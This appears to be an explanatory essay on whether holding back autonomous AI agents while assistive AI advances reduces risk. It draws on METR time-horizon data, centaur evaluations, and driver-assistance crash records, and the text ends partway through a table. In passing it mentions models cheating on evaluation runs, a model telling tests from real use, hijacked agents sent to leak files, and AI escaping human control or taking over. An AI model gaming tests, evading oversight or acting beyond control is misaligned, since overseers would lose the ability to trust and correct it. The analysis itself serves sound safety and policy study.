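# Whether delaying autonomous AI relative to assistive AI reduces risk

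## What it means to hold back autonomy while assistance advances

AI systems differ in how much they do without a person. Assistive systems answer questions, draft text or suggest the next line of code, and leave the decisions to the user. Autonomous systems take a goal and work towards it for minutes or hours, opening web pages, running programs, sending messages and sometimes spending money. Some researchers want assistive systems to advance ahead of autonomous ones, so that ways of supervising autonomous AI exist before it is widespread. Their proposal would still allow autonomous AI later.

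Assistive AI gives advice or writes drafts, while a person decides and acts at each step. Autonomous AI, usually called an agent, takes many actions toward a goal without a person approving each one.

### One task, done both ways

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates the difference with a single request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out in 2022. In the example, the AI model and its tools (a web browser, a code runner and a document editor) stay the same, and only how much the person does changes.

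In the assistive version, the person decides to start with published reports. The AI suggests search terms and summarises a report when the person clicks a button. Later, the person downloads some data and opens a code editor, where the AI offers to complete lines of code. In the autonomous version, the AI drafts a plan, reads the literature, changes the plan when it meets an obstacle, picks datasets, writes the analysis, draws the charts and polishes the report. The person can read a log of this work and press an emergency off switch, but has no other control.

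The model is equally capable in both versions. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, which a developer can make separately from deciding how capable the model should be. They put three more roles between the two extremes.

| The person's role | How the research request goes | Example, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person plans and works; the AI helps on request | Microsoft Copilot |
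| Collaborator | Both edit a plan and split the work; the person can take over any part | OpenAI Operator (despite its name) |
| Consultant | The AI plans and does most of the work, and asks for the person's views along the way | Gemini Deep Research |
| Approver | The AI stops only for passwords, dead ends and actions that need a sign-off | Devin, a coding agent |
| Observer | The AI does everything; the person can watch or shut it down | The AI Scientist, a research system |

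A user in the operator role is using assistive AI, and a user in the approver or observer role is overseeing an agent. The roles in the middle of the table are harder to classify, and a rule that delays "autonomy" would have to draw its line among them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 prominent agents. To be included, a product had to reach at least the collaborator level, reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, and be able to change things on a computer. A rule with the same criteria would cover ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. A rule against the observer role alone would have covered very few products on sale in mid-2025, when both examples that Feng and colleagues gave for that role were research systems.

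An agent's risk also depends on what it can do, not only on how closely it is supervised. Feng and colleagues point out that a program with only a calculator can run all day without anyone watching, while an agent with dozens of tools may check with its user constantly. The calculator program is more autonomous but can do far less damage.

### Where a delay can fall

A developer can hold autonomy back in training, at release or in use.

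A developer can delay autonomy in training by skipping or postponing the reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outcomes) that teaches a model to complete long tasks. This is the most thorough form of delay, because the model lacks the ability and there is no agent for anyone to steal or switch on. It is probably also the hardest form to apply without holding back assistance, since planning well and recovering from mistakes also make a model a better adviser. It is unclear how far a developer could train an excellent adviser without also producing most of an agent.

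Delay at release means that the agent exists but the public cannot use it. For example, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that make purchases on their own, because an agent with access to a bank account could drain it. Even for AI far beyond human ability, the philosopher Nick Bostrom finds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that under many assumptions the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. A delay at release protects customers, but it does much less to reduce the risk from what the agent might do inside the company that built it.

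Delaying autonomy in use means limiting what an agent is permitted to do. An office might let an agent read its email but require a person to approve each message before the agent sends it. Feng and colleagues propose a more formal limit, an "autonomy certificate" in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. Adding a tool could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it. Permissions are easy to impose, but whoever controls the settings can quickly lift them.

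### Protective technology first

Bostrom named the general principle "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper that Nielsen (2024) quotes at length in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Bostrom doubted that bans could hold, because he thought somebody would probably build any technology that has large commercial value and needs neither rare materials nor large factories. But he thought people could influence the order in which technologies are developed, so they should try to slow dangerous ones and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences to be in place before many independent powers had the means of attack.

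For AI, the principle would favour assistive systems and oversight tools over agents. Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, is not sure that technologies can be sorted this way. A missile shield may make its owner more willing to strike first, even though it looks defensive. Bostrom included superintelligence in his 2002 list of technologies worth speeding up because he thought it would help against other dangers. Nielsen suspects few people would include it today.

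The same doubt applies to assistive AI. A coding assistant can help a safety researcher build a monitor for agents, and it can help another engineer build the agent. The assistant is protective if it helps the safety researcher more, and that could change from one year to the next. Nielsen's advice to keep re-evaluating whether a technology is protective seems right here, though it makes for an awkward policy.

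Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, came to a similar recommendation in 2012 by thinking about how software works. The post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument, which was part of a criticism of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the dangers of superhuman AI. Karnofsky describes two kinds of program, both of which use a fixed set of data D to calculate which action A would maximise a quantity P. A "tool" then shows the user A, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an "agent" carries out A. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car.

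Since a tool and an agent differ only in the last step, programmers who can separate the steps can choose to build the tool. Karnofsky thought a very capable tool could be extremely useful and would be far safer than an agent. People could inspect its reasoning without fearing deliberate deception, and could test a goal on it before giving that goal to an agent. They might even use it to help work out how to make agents safe. He also described how autonomy could grow. At first, a person reviews every proposal to collect more data, and the programmers remove particular review steps once those steps have proved reliable.

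According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that tools pose many of the same specification and safety difficulties as agents. Commenters on the reproduced post added that a tool is easy to turn into an agent and that people can use tools to build agents.

Evidence from language models partly supports both sides. A language-model agent writes out its next action as text, and separate software then executes it, so a developer can put a person between the two. Removing that person takes only a small change to the software. Karnofsky's confidence that a tool would have no reason to mislead applies less well to language models. He was picturing programs in which engineers write the scoring and display steps and can read both, but nobody writes the steps inside a language model.

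### Two current advocates

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face rank systems by how much of the program the model controls. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model picks between branches, chooses which function to run, and decides whether to keep going. At the top level, the only one they oppose, the system can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. At lower levels, developers still control which code the agent can reach and can, for instance, block contact with third parties. An agent that writes its own code can create vulnerabilities that its developers didn't foresee.

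They reached this view by collecting product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, sorting the claimed benefits and harms under values such as accuracy and privacy, and asking how each changes as autonomy rises. They concluded that risks to safety, security and privacy increase, while for efficiency and helpfulness both benefits and risks increase. This is a structured argument, not a measurement of how often agents do harm. Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example is a good reason to keep a person in charge of a single catastrophic decision, but it is less relevant to an agent that makes hundreds of small ones.

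Mitchell and colleagues also want more than a delay. They write that if anyone builds artificial general intelligence, humans should always keep some level of control over it.

The economist Daron Acemoglu's *Two models for agentic AI* (2025) contrasts "AI as adviser", which gives people tailored recommendations, with "autonomous AI", which decides for them. He argues that people learn and find purpose by making decisions, and that an industry devoted to autonomous agents would automate more jobs and end any hope of widely shared prosperity.

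He gives most weight to bargaining. A buyer and a seller may both gain from a deal and still fight over the price. Few buyers have the nerve to hold out for the lowest price, and most care about their reputation. A company could train an agent never to give way, and a seller with no other customers would have to accept its price. If both sides had such agents, each negotiation would become a game of chicken in which neither driver swerves. An AI adviser might recommend the same hard line, but a person would choose whether to follow it.

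Most of this would still be true if agents worked perfectly and did exactly what their owners wanted. Better oversight tools would therefore not address Acemoglu's argument, which supports a lasting preference for AI advisers more than it supports waiting until agents are safe.

### The risks at stake

The case for delay rests on three dangers: accidents, misuse and loss of human control. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment, discusses all three. On accidents, it found that no combination of current methods removes failures entirely and that people have less chance to step in before an agent's failure does harm, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Staufer and colleagues explain that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, for example by running malicious code, whereas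 an agent can break into a website directly.

Requiring human approval can help against one of the two forms of misuse. When an outsider hijacks someone else's agent and instructs it to send out confidential files, the approval step gives the owner a chance to notice. It offers no protection against a user with bad intentions, because that user is also the person approving the action.

Loss of control is the most speculative of these dangers and the one most closely tied to autonomy. ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report* describes it as a hypothetical situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control may be difficult. It could begin inside a laboratory, so a delay that only keeps agents off the market would not prevent it.

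### Four conditions

No one has tried the policy as a whole. The available evidence comes from cases in which some part of it happened, and those cases bear on four conditions. A delay reduces risk only if all four hold:

1. The delay is real. Agents arrive later than they otherwise would, and assistance keeps advancing.
2. The assistive stage is itself safer than the autonomous stage that it postpones.
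3. People use the time to make agents safer.
4. Nothing undoes the gain afterwards.

A real delay has to overcome strong commercial interest. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued, 24 were released or received major agentic updates in 2024 or 2025. Feng and colleagues suspect that part of the pressure toward autonomy comes from benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compete, because these mostly measure how well an AI completes a task alone. Changing the benchmarks is one suggested way to reduce that pressure. Nielsen is less pessimistic than Bostrom about slowing a profitable technology. He notes that opponents of nuclear power seem to have stopped or delayed some kinds of reactor without an outright ban, by making them expensive to develop.

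Having a person in the loop makes a system safer only if that person reviews what they approve. Feng and colleagues warn of "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who approve whatever appears on the screen. They compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a single approval first. The second nominally has less autonomy, but the risks are similar if the user clicks "yes" without checking.

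Bostrom's model gives a sense of how much a delay has to achieve. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence arrived safely and medicine then kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only options were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would lengthen expected life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, which means any x below about 97%.

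The more realistic question is when to launch. For someone with 40 years of life expectancy, waiting a year means roughly a one-in-40 chance of dying before the launch. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%, the wait is worthwhile only if a year of safety work lowers that risk below about 18%. Bostrom finds that an early launch is better when safety progress is either very fast or very slow, because fast progress soon leaves little to gain from waiting longer and slow progress makes waiting pointless.

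He counts only the interests of people now alive, and he models superintelligence, which is a far larger step than an agent that books flights. His basic model also holds the death rate constant during the wait. If assistive AI kept improving medicine in the meantime, waiting would do less harm than these figures imply. There is also safety work to do during the wait, because Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of their 30 products and no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries.

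The gain could still disappear later. Critics of delay expect a capability overhang, in which abilities that could quickly be drawn out of existing models go unused and then arrive all at once. They also expect careful developers to lose the lead to careless ones. Karnofsky answered an early version of this objection, that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He said that anyone so reckless would also ignore safety research, and that the remedy was security measures to stop such people from launching agents. Those measures are harder to arrange if Nielsen is right that tiny teams can often, within a few years, outperform systems that once took enormous resources. Users may also want agents. One commenter on Karnofsky's argument pointed to autopilots and high-frequency trading, where people handed over control because the machines were faster or better.

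Which of these problems is worst depends on the stage at which a developer delays. A developer that trains an agent but withholds it, or releases it with tight permissions, keeps its technical position but builds up unused ability that could suddenly come into use. If it never trains the agent, it builds up less of this ability but runs a greater risk that someone else will train one first.

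## Benchmarks: whether measuring assistance instead of autonomy would buy time

Benchmark reform would act on training, the earliest stage at which a developer can hold autonomy back. If the prominent tests measured how well a model helps a person instead of how well it works alone, developers might put more effort into assistance. Much of the reform's appeal is that it needs no law or agreement between rivals. Its value depends on how strongly developers respond to scores, and on whether people could still anticipate dangerous autonomy if the main scores measured something else.

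### The time horizon

The most closely watched measure of autonomy is the time horizon, which the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the time horizon is not how long the AI works.

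The calculation, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starts with people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then connects the model to a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and act in a loop, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve for the chance of success p on a task that takes a person t minutes:

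p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

A more capable model has a higher a, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as task length t increases. That chance is one half when a = b ln t, so the 50% time horizon is e^(a/b). The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b).

METR's first estimate for GPT-5, for example, was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

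METR originally found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements again in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, near the fast end of January's interval.

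METR does not measure every model. After its update of 8 May 2026, its list still had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Its general reasons for such gaps are that it has limited staff, that an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and that it publishes only estimates it can stand behind. METR also needs tasks that a model fails in order to find the model's limit, and it had few such tasks left for the strongest models. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The problem had already appeared in its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was 12 hours with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

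The trend is more robust than the individual scores. LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. January's new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one GPT-4 version by 57%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

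METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and results that software can mark, whereas an employee often has to work out what the task is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its internal agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the real horizon at 80% success is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, respectively 33 and 41 times shorter than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies. His OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks. A reform could therefore slow progress on METR's chart without slowing progress in practical autonomy, or the reverse.

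### Scoring a person and an AI together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, propose that machine-learning researchers use "centaur evaluations" more often. In these tests, a person and an AI solve a task jointly. The test's designer has to decide who the person is, what training they get, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. The designer may also keep transcripts, which help show why a team failed.

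Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* describes the scoring in terms borrowed from economics. If K is the AI's computing budget and L is the person's time in minutes, the team's performance is Y = g(K, L). Evaluators can then compare the person alone, g(0, L), the AI alone, g(K, 0), and the two together, and estimate how much one more minute of human time would add. Suppose an analyst scores 50 alone, a model scores 70 alone and the pair score 80. Working together adds 30 points to the analyst's score and 10 to the model's, but an ordinary benchmark would record only the model's 70.

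Haupt and Brynjolfsson give scientific as well as social reasons for measuring assistance instead of autonomy. Strong models soon reach the top of exam-style tests, which then no longer separate good models from better ones. Tests without human participants also can't easily show whether a model explains itself well or helps a user catch its mistakes.

The social reason is the "Turing Trap," which the economist Brynjolfsson described in a 2022 essay and named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. He worries that machines built to imitate people become substitutes for them, so that workers lose bargaining power while wealth and political influence become concentrated among the machines' owners. He calls this a trap because people who have lost that power would struggle to regain it. If machines extend what people can do, people remain necessary and keep a claim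 on the proceeds. He thinks engineers, managers and policymakers have too much incentive to automate. Like Acemoglu's preference for AI advisers, this argument would hold even if agents were perfectly safe.

The design has a weakness as a way to delay autonomy, because a model that scores 95 alone will probably also do well in a team, where the person can accept its answer. If the score penalizes human time, a developer can raise it by making the model need less of the person's time, which is a step towards autonomy. Scoring only what the person adds would not fix this, since a developer could raise that score by making the model worse on its own. The best remedy is probably to change the interface, by giving the person information that the model lacks or reserving certain decisions for them, so that a model could score well only by working with the person.

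The Stanford lab describes Haupt and Brynjolfsson's own evaluations as "currently being prepared". It says such tests are rare because studies with people are expensive, slow and harder to reproduce, and because many machine-learning teams have little training in experimental design. Simulated people would be cheaper, but nobody has yet built a simulation that researchers widely trust. To get around these problems, the lab suggests paying crowd workers, comparing models among a product's real users, or holding competitions between human-AI teams.

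### METR's trials with developers

METR has already run two trials that are close to centaur evaluations. It asked experienced open-source programmers to list tasks they planned to do anyway, then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The programmers recorded how long each took. In the Stanford lab's terms, the trials hold output (Y) roughly fixed and measure how much human labor (L) falls when AI (K) becomes available, though they don't score the AI alone.

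METR published the second trial's results in February 2026, alongside those of the first.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The first trial surprised many people because it found that programmers were slower with AI. The second covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories and suggests a speed-up, but both of its intervals include zero. METR considers it a poor guide to the real effect. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would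 take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were the most likely to be missing.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It estimates a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to err toward a higher estimate.

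The trials suggest that assistance would be hard to use as the main benchmark score. As AI gets more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, which makes it harder to compare assisted work with unassisted work. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or having each developer work either with AI or without it throughout, though it expects the second option to make recruitment even harder. Trials are also slow. METR can evaluate a model's time horizon in a couple of weeks, while the second trial began in August and produced results in February.

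By then, the trial no longer cleanly measured assistance either. Many of the programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and some did other work while an agent ran, which made their recorded times unreliable. A test of human-AI teams will favor more autonomous AI whenever a team can best finish the task by handing work to an agent.

### What a slowdown would buy

The value of any reform depends on how much it slows autonomy. Suppose that autonomy grows at a steady rate r and that some milestone is T days away, so that the distance left is rT. If reform cuts the rate by a fraction f, covering the distance takes rT / ((1 − f)r), or T/(1 − f) days. Subtracting the original T leaves a delay of

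fT / (1 − f).

For a milestone two years away, the delays are:

| Slowdown (f) | Delay |
|---|---|
| 5% | 38 days |
| 10% | 81 days |
| 25% | 243 days |
| 50% | 730 days |

Reaching a working year (2,000 hours) from a working week (40 hours) on METR's scale is an example of a two-year milestone. That is growth by a factor of 50, or about 5.6 doublings, which take about 740 days at 131 days each. At the faster pace of 3.6 months per doubling, they take about 620 days, and a 10% slowdown would then delay the milestone by only 69 days.

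These gains are small compared with the uncertainty about when the milestone will arrive. Based on January's confidence interval for the doubling time, the milestone could be anywhere from about 600 to 910 days away, a range nearly four times as wide as the 81-day gain. A 10% slowdown would lengthen the doubling time from 131 days to 146, which is still inside the interval. It would take a slowdown of about 19% to move it outside. The chart might therefore never show whether a modest reform had worked.

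The formula also holds only if the slowdown lasts until the milestone. If growth returns to its old rate after S days, the delay is only fS, so a 10% slowdown that fades after a year delays the milestone by 36 days. If the delay made later progress faster, the net delay would be even shorter.

Better assistants could cancel the delay by speeding up AI research. If measuring assistance slows progress on autonomy by a fraction f, but the improved assistants make AI researchers faster by a fraction s, autonomy grows at (1 − f)(1 + s) times its old rate. The delay disappears once s reaches f/(1 − f), so a speed-up of only about 11% would cancel a 10% slowdown.

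This worry is realistic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which staff used largely as a research assistant while people stayed in control. That attribution is open to dispute, since Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that more spending and other inputs explain much of the faster pace. But benchmark reform would encourage this kind of assistance, and even a small part of such an effect would cancel a 10% slowdown.

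### How strongly scores steer developers

Nobody has measured f, but some evidence suggests that it is more than trivial. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time-horizon scores, and Wall Street investors study the chart of those scores for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading. A company that can raise money by scoring well on a benchmark has a reason to train for it.

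Changing benchmarks would not remove developers' other reasons to build agents. Agents bring in revenue, and the companies want them for their own research. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay. When the company asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. OpenAI also tracks how often its agents succeed on internal tasks, so it would know which model was the better agent even without public leaderboards.

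Training methods also favor autonomy. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning works best where software can check an answer automatically, as in coding and mathematics. Such tasks can serve as both tests and training material. A centaur evaluation needs a person in every attempt, and a developer cannot hire people for the enormous number of attempts that training requires. Until someone builds a convincing simulated user, developers could compete on centaur scores but would have no cheap way to train for them. Progress on assistance might then stay slow while agents kept improving.

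From May 2026 until it released an update with longer tasks in November, METR could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the strongest models had no reliable score. This was an accidental test, the only one so far, of what happens when a leading score stops working. If competition over that score had been driving autonomy, growth might have slowed, but November's figures showed the horizon still doubling every few months. This is weak evidence, because other tests of agents remained in use and developers could expect METR to return with harder tasks.

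A slowdown of 10% or less from benchmarks alone looks much more plausible than one of 50%. A centaur score might do more if large customers used it to choose products, because it would then affect revenue as well as reputation.

### The case for publishing what agents can do

In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped set up the evaluation project that became METR, argued that information about the abilities and limits of agents reduces risk overall, even if it also attracts investment. His argument is a reason to be wary of moving attention away from autonomy. Some people who worried about AI risk thought that publishing the project's findings would speed up the technology. The information Christiano meant was test tasks, results, and descriptions of what agents do well and badly, along with small improvements in agent design where testers could not separate them from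 the results.

He accepted that publishing evaluations could speed up AI progress. People who have underestimated AI may invest more once they learn better, and a good account of a model's weaknesses may show researchers what to fix. But he expected these effects to be modest. The people pushing hardest for faster progress already work with the models every day and learn little from a published evaluation. They are also running short of computing power and trained staff, so further enthusiasm adds less and less progress. He also thought early investment makes later growth harder, because it uses up gains that would otherwise come quickly later.

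But Christiano also thought that outsiders learn a great deal. Governments respond to evidence of dangerous abilities, and a company that underestimates its own model may guard it too loosely. Even a careful company can make this mistake, for example by assuming that a model cannot tell a test from the real world. He thought a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut risk by "tens of percent", and his "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration.

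Christiano based that ratio on personal judgement rather than data, and said he had not made a complete case. The history of METR's chart is partly evidence against his view. Investors were among the outsiders who learned from it, and The Indian Express links hundreds of billions of dollars in spending on chips and data centres to the hope of keeping its curve rising. Christiano had allowed for more investment, but he was counting on the warning to affect policy more than the excitement affected spending.

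More recent events fit his view better. On 5 November 2026 METR published its findings about Anthropic, after four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the report the most influential new evidence behind a sharp rise in alarm among people who study AI risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until security and alignment are much better. Most of those who reacted were already worried about AI, though, so the episode is better evidence that such information influences specialists than that it influences governments.

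Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the report before release. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research. Competitors could gain a lot from an account of how the company became faster, but they would find little to copy in a figure for how much a model can do. The case for publishing is therefore stronger for results than for methods, and Christiano's willingness to include some details of agent design is the part of his position most open to challenge.

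### Measuring autonomy without a league table

Supporters of reform can accept most of Christiano's argument, because anyone could still measure autonomy as long as developers stopped competing on the results. A safety institute could test how long a task an agent can handle, and a government could act on the results, while advertisements and leaderboards featured scores for human-AI teams.

OpenAI's approach is a partial step in this direction. It wants AI companies to be required to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable ones. The figures for its own agents come from its employees' tasks, so they show a trend over time but don't allow a fair ranking against other companies. People will rank them anyway, as Naam does in putting OpenAI's 16 minutes beside Google's 9.

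METR's experience shows how hard the separation is to maintain. It set out to help the public and policymakers understand the pace of progress, but its chart still became a contest. Any public score for a named model can end up in a press release. Evaluators could share results only with regulators, but then the public would lose the warning that Christiano valued, and outsiders would have to trust an account they could not check. After Anthropic's redactions, one sceptic of rapid AI progress complained that METR's report was "missing too much", and METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

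As a compromise, evaluators could publish the longest time horizon that any model has reached, with its uncertainty, without naming the model's developer. Governments and the public would learn nearly as much about the danger, and the leading company would have less to advertise. But with only a few companies at the frontier, readers would often guess the name, and the company could confirm it. An evaluator could require companies to keep their results private as a condition of testing, but METR depends on their cooperation for access to unreleased models, so it is in a weak position to insist.

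## Driver assistance and driverless cars: whether the assistive stage is safer

Slowing autonomous AI reduces risk only if the assistive AI that people use in the meantime is safer. People usually expect it to be safer because a person stays in charge and can catch the machine's mistakes. Driving is a test case because partly and fully automated cars have both been on public roads long enough to have crash records.

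The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels, which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) explains in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. General Motors' Super Cruise is an example. At Level 3, which is very rare, the driver need not watch constantly but must take over when the car signals. Waymo's robotaxis are at Level 4 and drive without human supervision under certain conditions. Level 5 cars, which could drive unsupervised anywhere, don't exist yet.

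Many ordinary cars also have crash avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking, which act only when a collision looks likely. The person drives and the machine catches their mistakes, so these features are closer to assistive AI than partial automation is. Partial automation is also called "driver assistance", but the machine does the driving and the person is supposed to catch its mistakes, which is more like supervising an agent.

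### Why people supervise machines badly

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained the difficulty long before either kind of car was on sale. She was writing about industrial plants where computers ran the process and human operators handled anything abnormal. Designers who thought operators unreliable had automated whatever they could and left the operators with the rest.

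One problem is that, as experiments have shown, even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

Operators also lose their skill. Someone who has only monitored a plant for months may handle the controls like a beginner, and won't have followed what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from a computer in an emergency doesn't have that time, and probably needs more skill than usual because something has gone wrong.

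Even an alert and well-practised supervisor would have trouble overseeing a computer that was installed because it makes better and faster decisions than a person. The supervisor can't check those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task".

Researchers use the term automation complacency for the habit of no longer checking a machine that has usually been right. The habit tends to get worse as the machine improves. A driver will probably stay alert if the car makes a mistake every ten minutes, but probably won't if it makes one every ten months.

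Some of this applies less to AI agents, because an agent can hold an email for an hour until its user approves it, while a car on a highway can't wait for its driver to work out what is happening. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. But people who supervise agents can still get bored, and some approve whatever the agent proposes. They may also be unable to judge the work of an agent with more expertise than they have.

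### Google's highway trials

Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, ran into these problems when it tested a highway assistant. In autumn 2012 it lent Lexus cars to employees from outside the project, according to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). The volunteers drove to the freeway themselves, settled into a lane and switched the system on. They had promised in writing to pay full attention and knew they were on camera. Business Insider's *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system* (2019) adds that Google called the system AutoPilot and threatened to take it away from anyone caught on camera breaking the rules.

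The volunteers found their commutes less tiring, but some soon stopped watching the road. One turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone with. Another fell asleep at about 55 mph. John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive at the time, later said that drivers found it hard to take over because "they have lost contextual awareness" (Arab News, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*).

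Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged. It cited research from Virginia Tech in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and a government study in which some took as long as 17 seconds. At 65 mph, a car covers about 480 feet in five seconds and 1,600 feet in 17. Google decided to build only cars that need no human driver.

The accounts of that decision differ a little. Krafcik dated the filmed tests to 2013 and linked the decision to the sleeping employee. Waymo's earlier account doesn't mention him and gives a second motive, to serve people who cannot drive. In either version, the trial recorded inattention and no crashes. It is good evidence that a signed promise, a camera and a threat don't keep people watching the road, but it can't show whether the assisted commutes were more dangerous than ordinary ones.

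### Crash records of partial automation

Cars that people own are a better source for that. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which works with IIHS, collects claims from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. IIHS (2024) describes its results for two manufacturers. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them. Adding Nissan's partial automation system, ProPILOT Assist, did not reduce claims further. BMW's partial automation likewise had no statistically significant benefit beyond that of the other features.

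Claims data mix highway crashes with parking-lot scrapes, so a benefit on highways might not show up in them. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for such a benefit in police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. She counted only rear-end and lane-departure crashes, the kinds that partial automation might prevent, and adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender. Her crash counts and rates imply that the Rogues with partial automation had been driven roughly 800 million miles.

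The table compares their crash rates with those of Rogues that had only the relevant crash avoidance features, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Crash type | Limited-access highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
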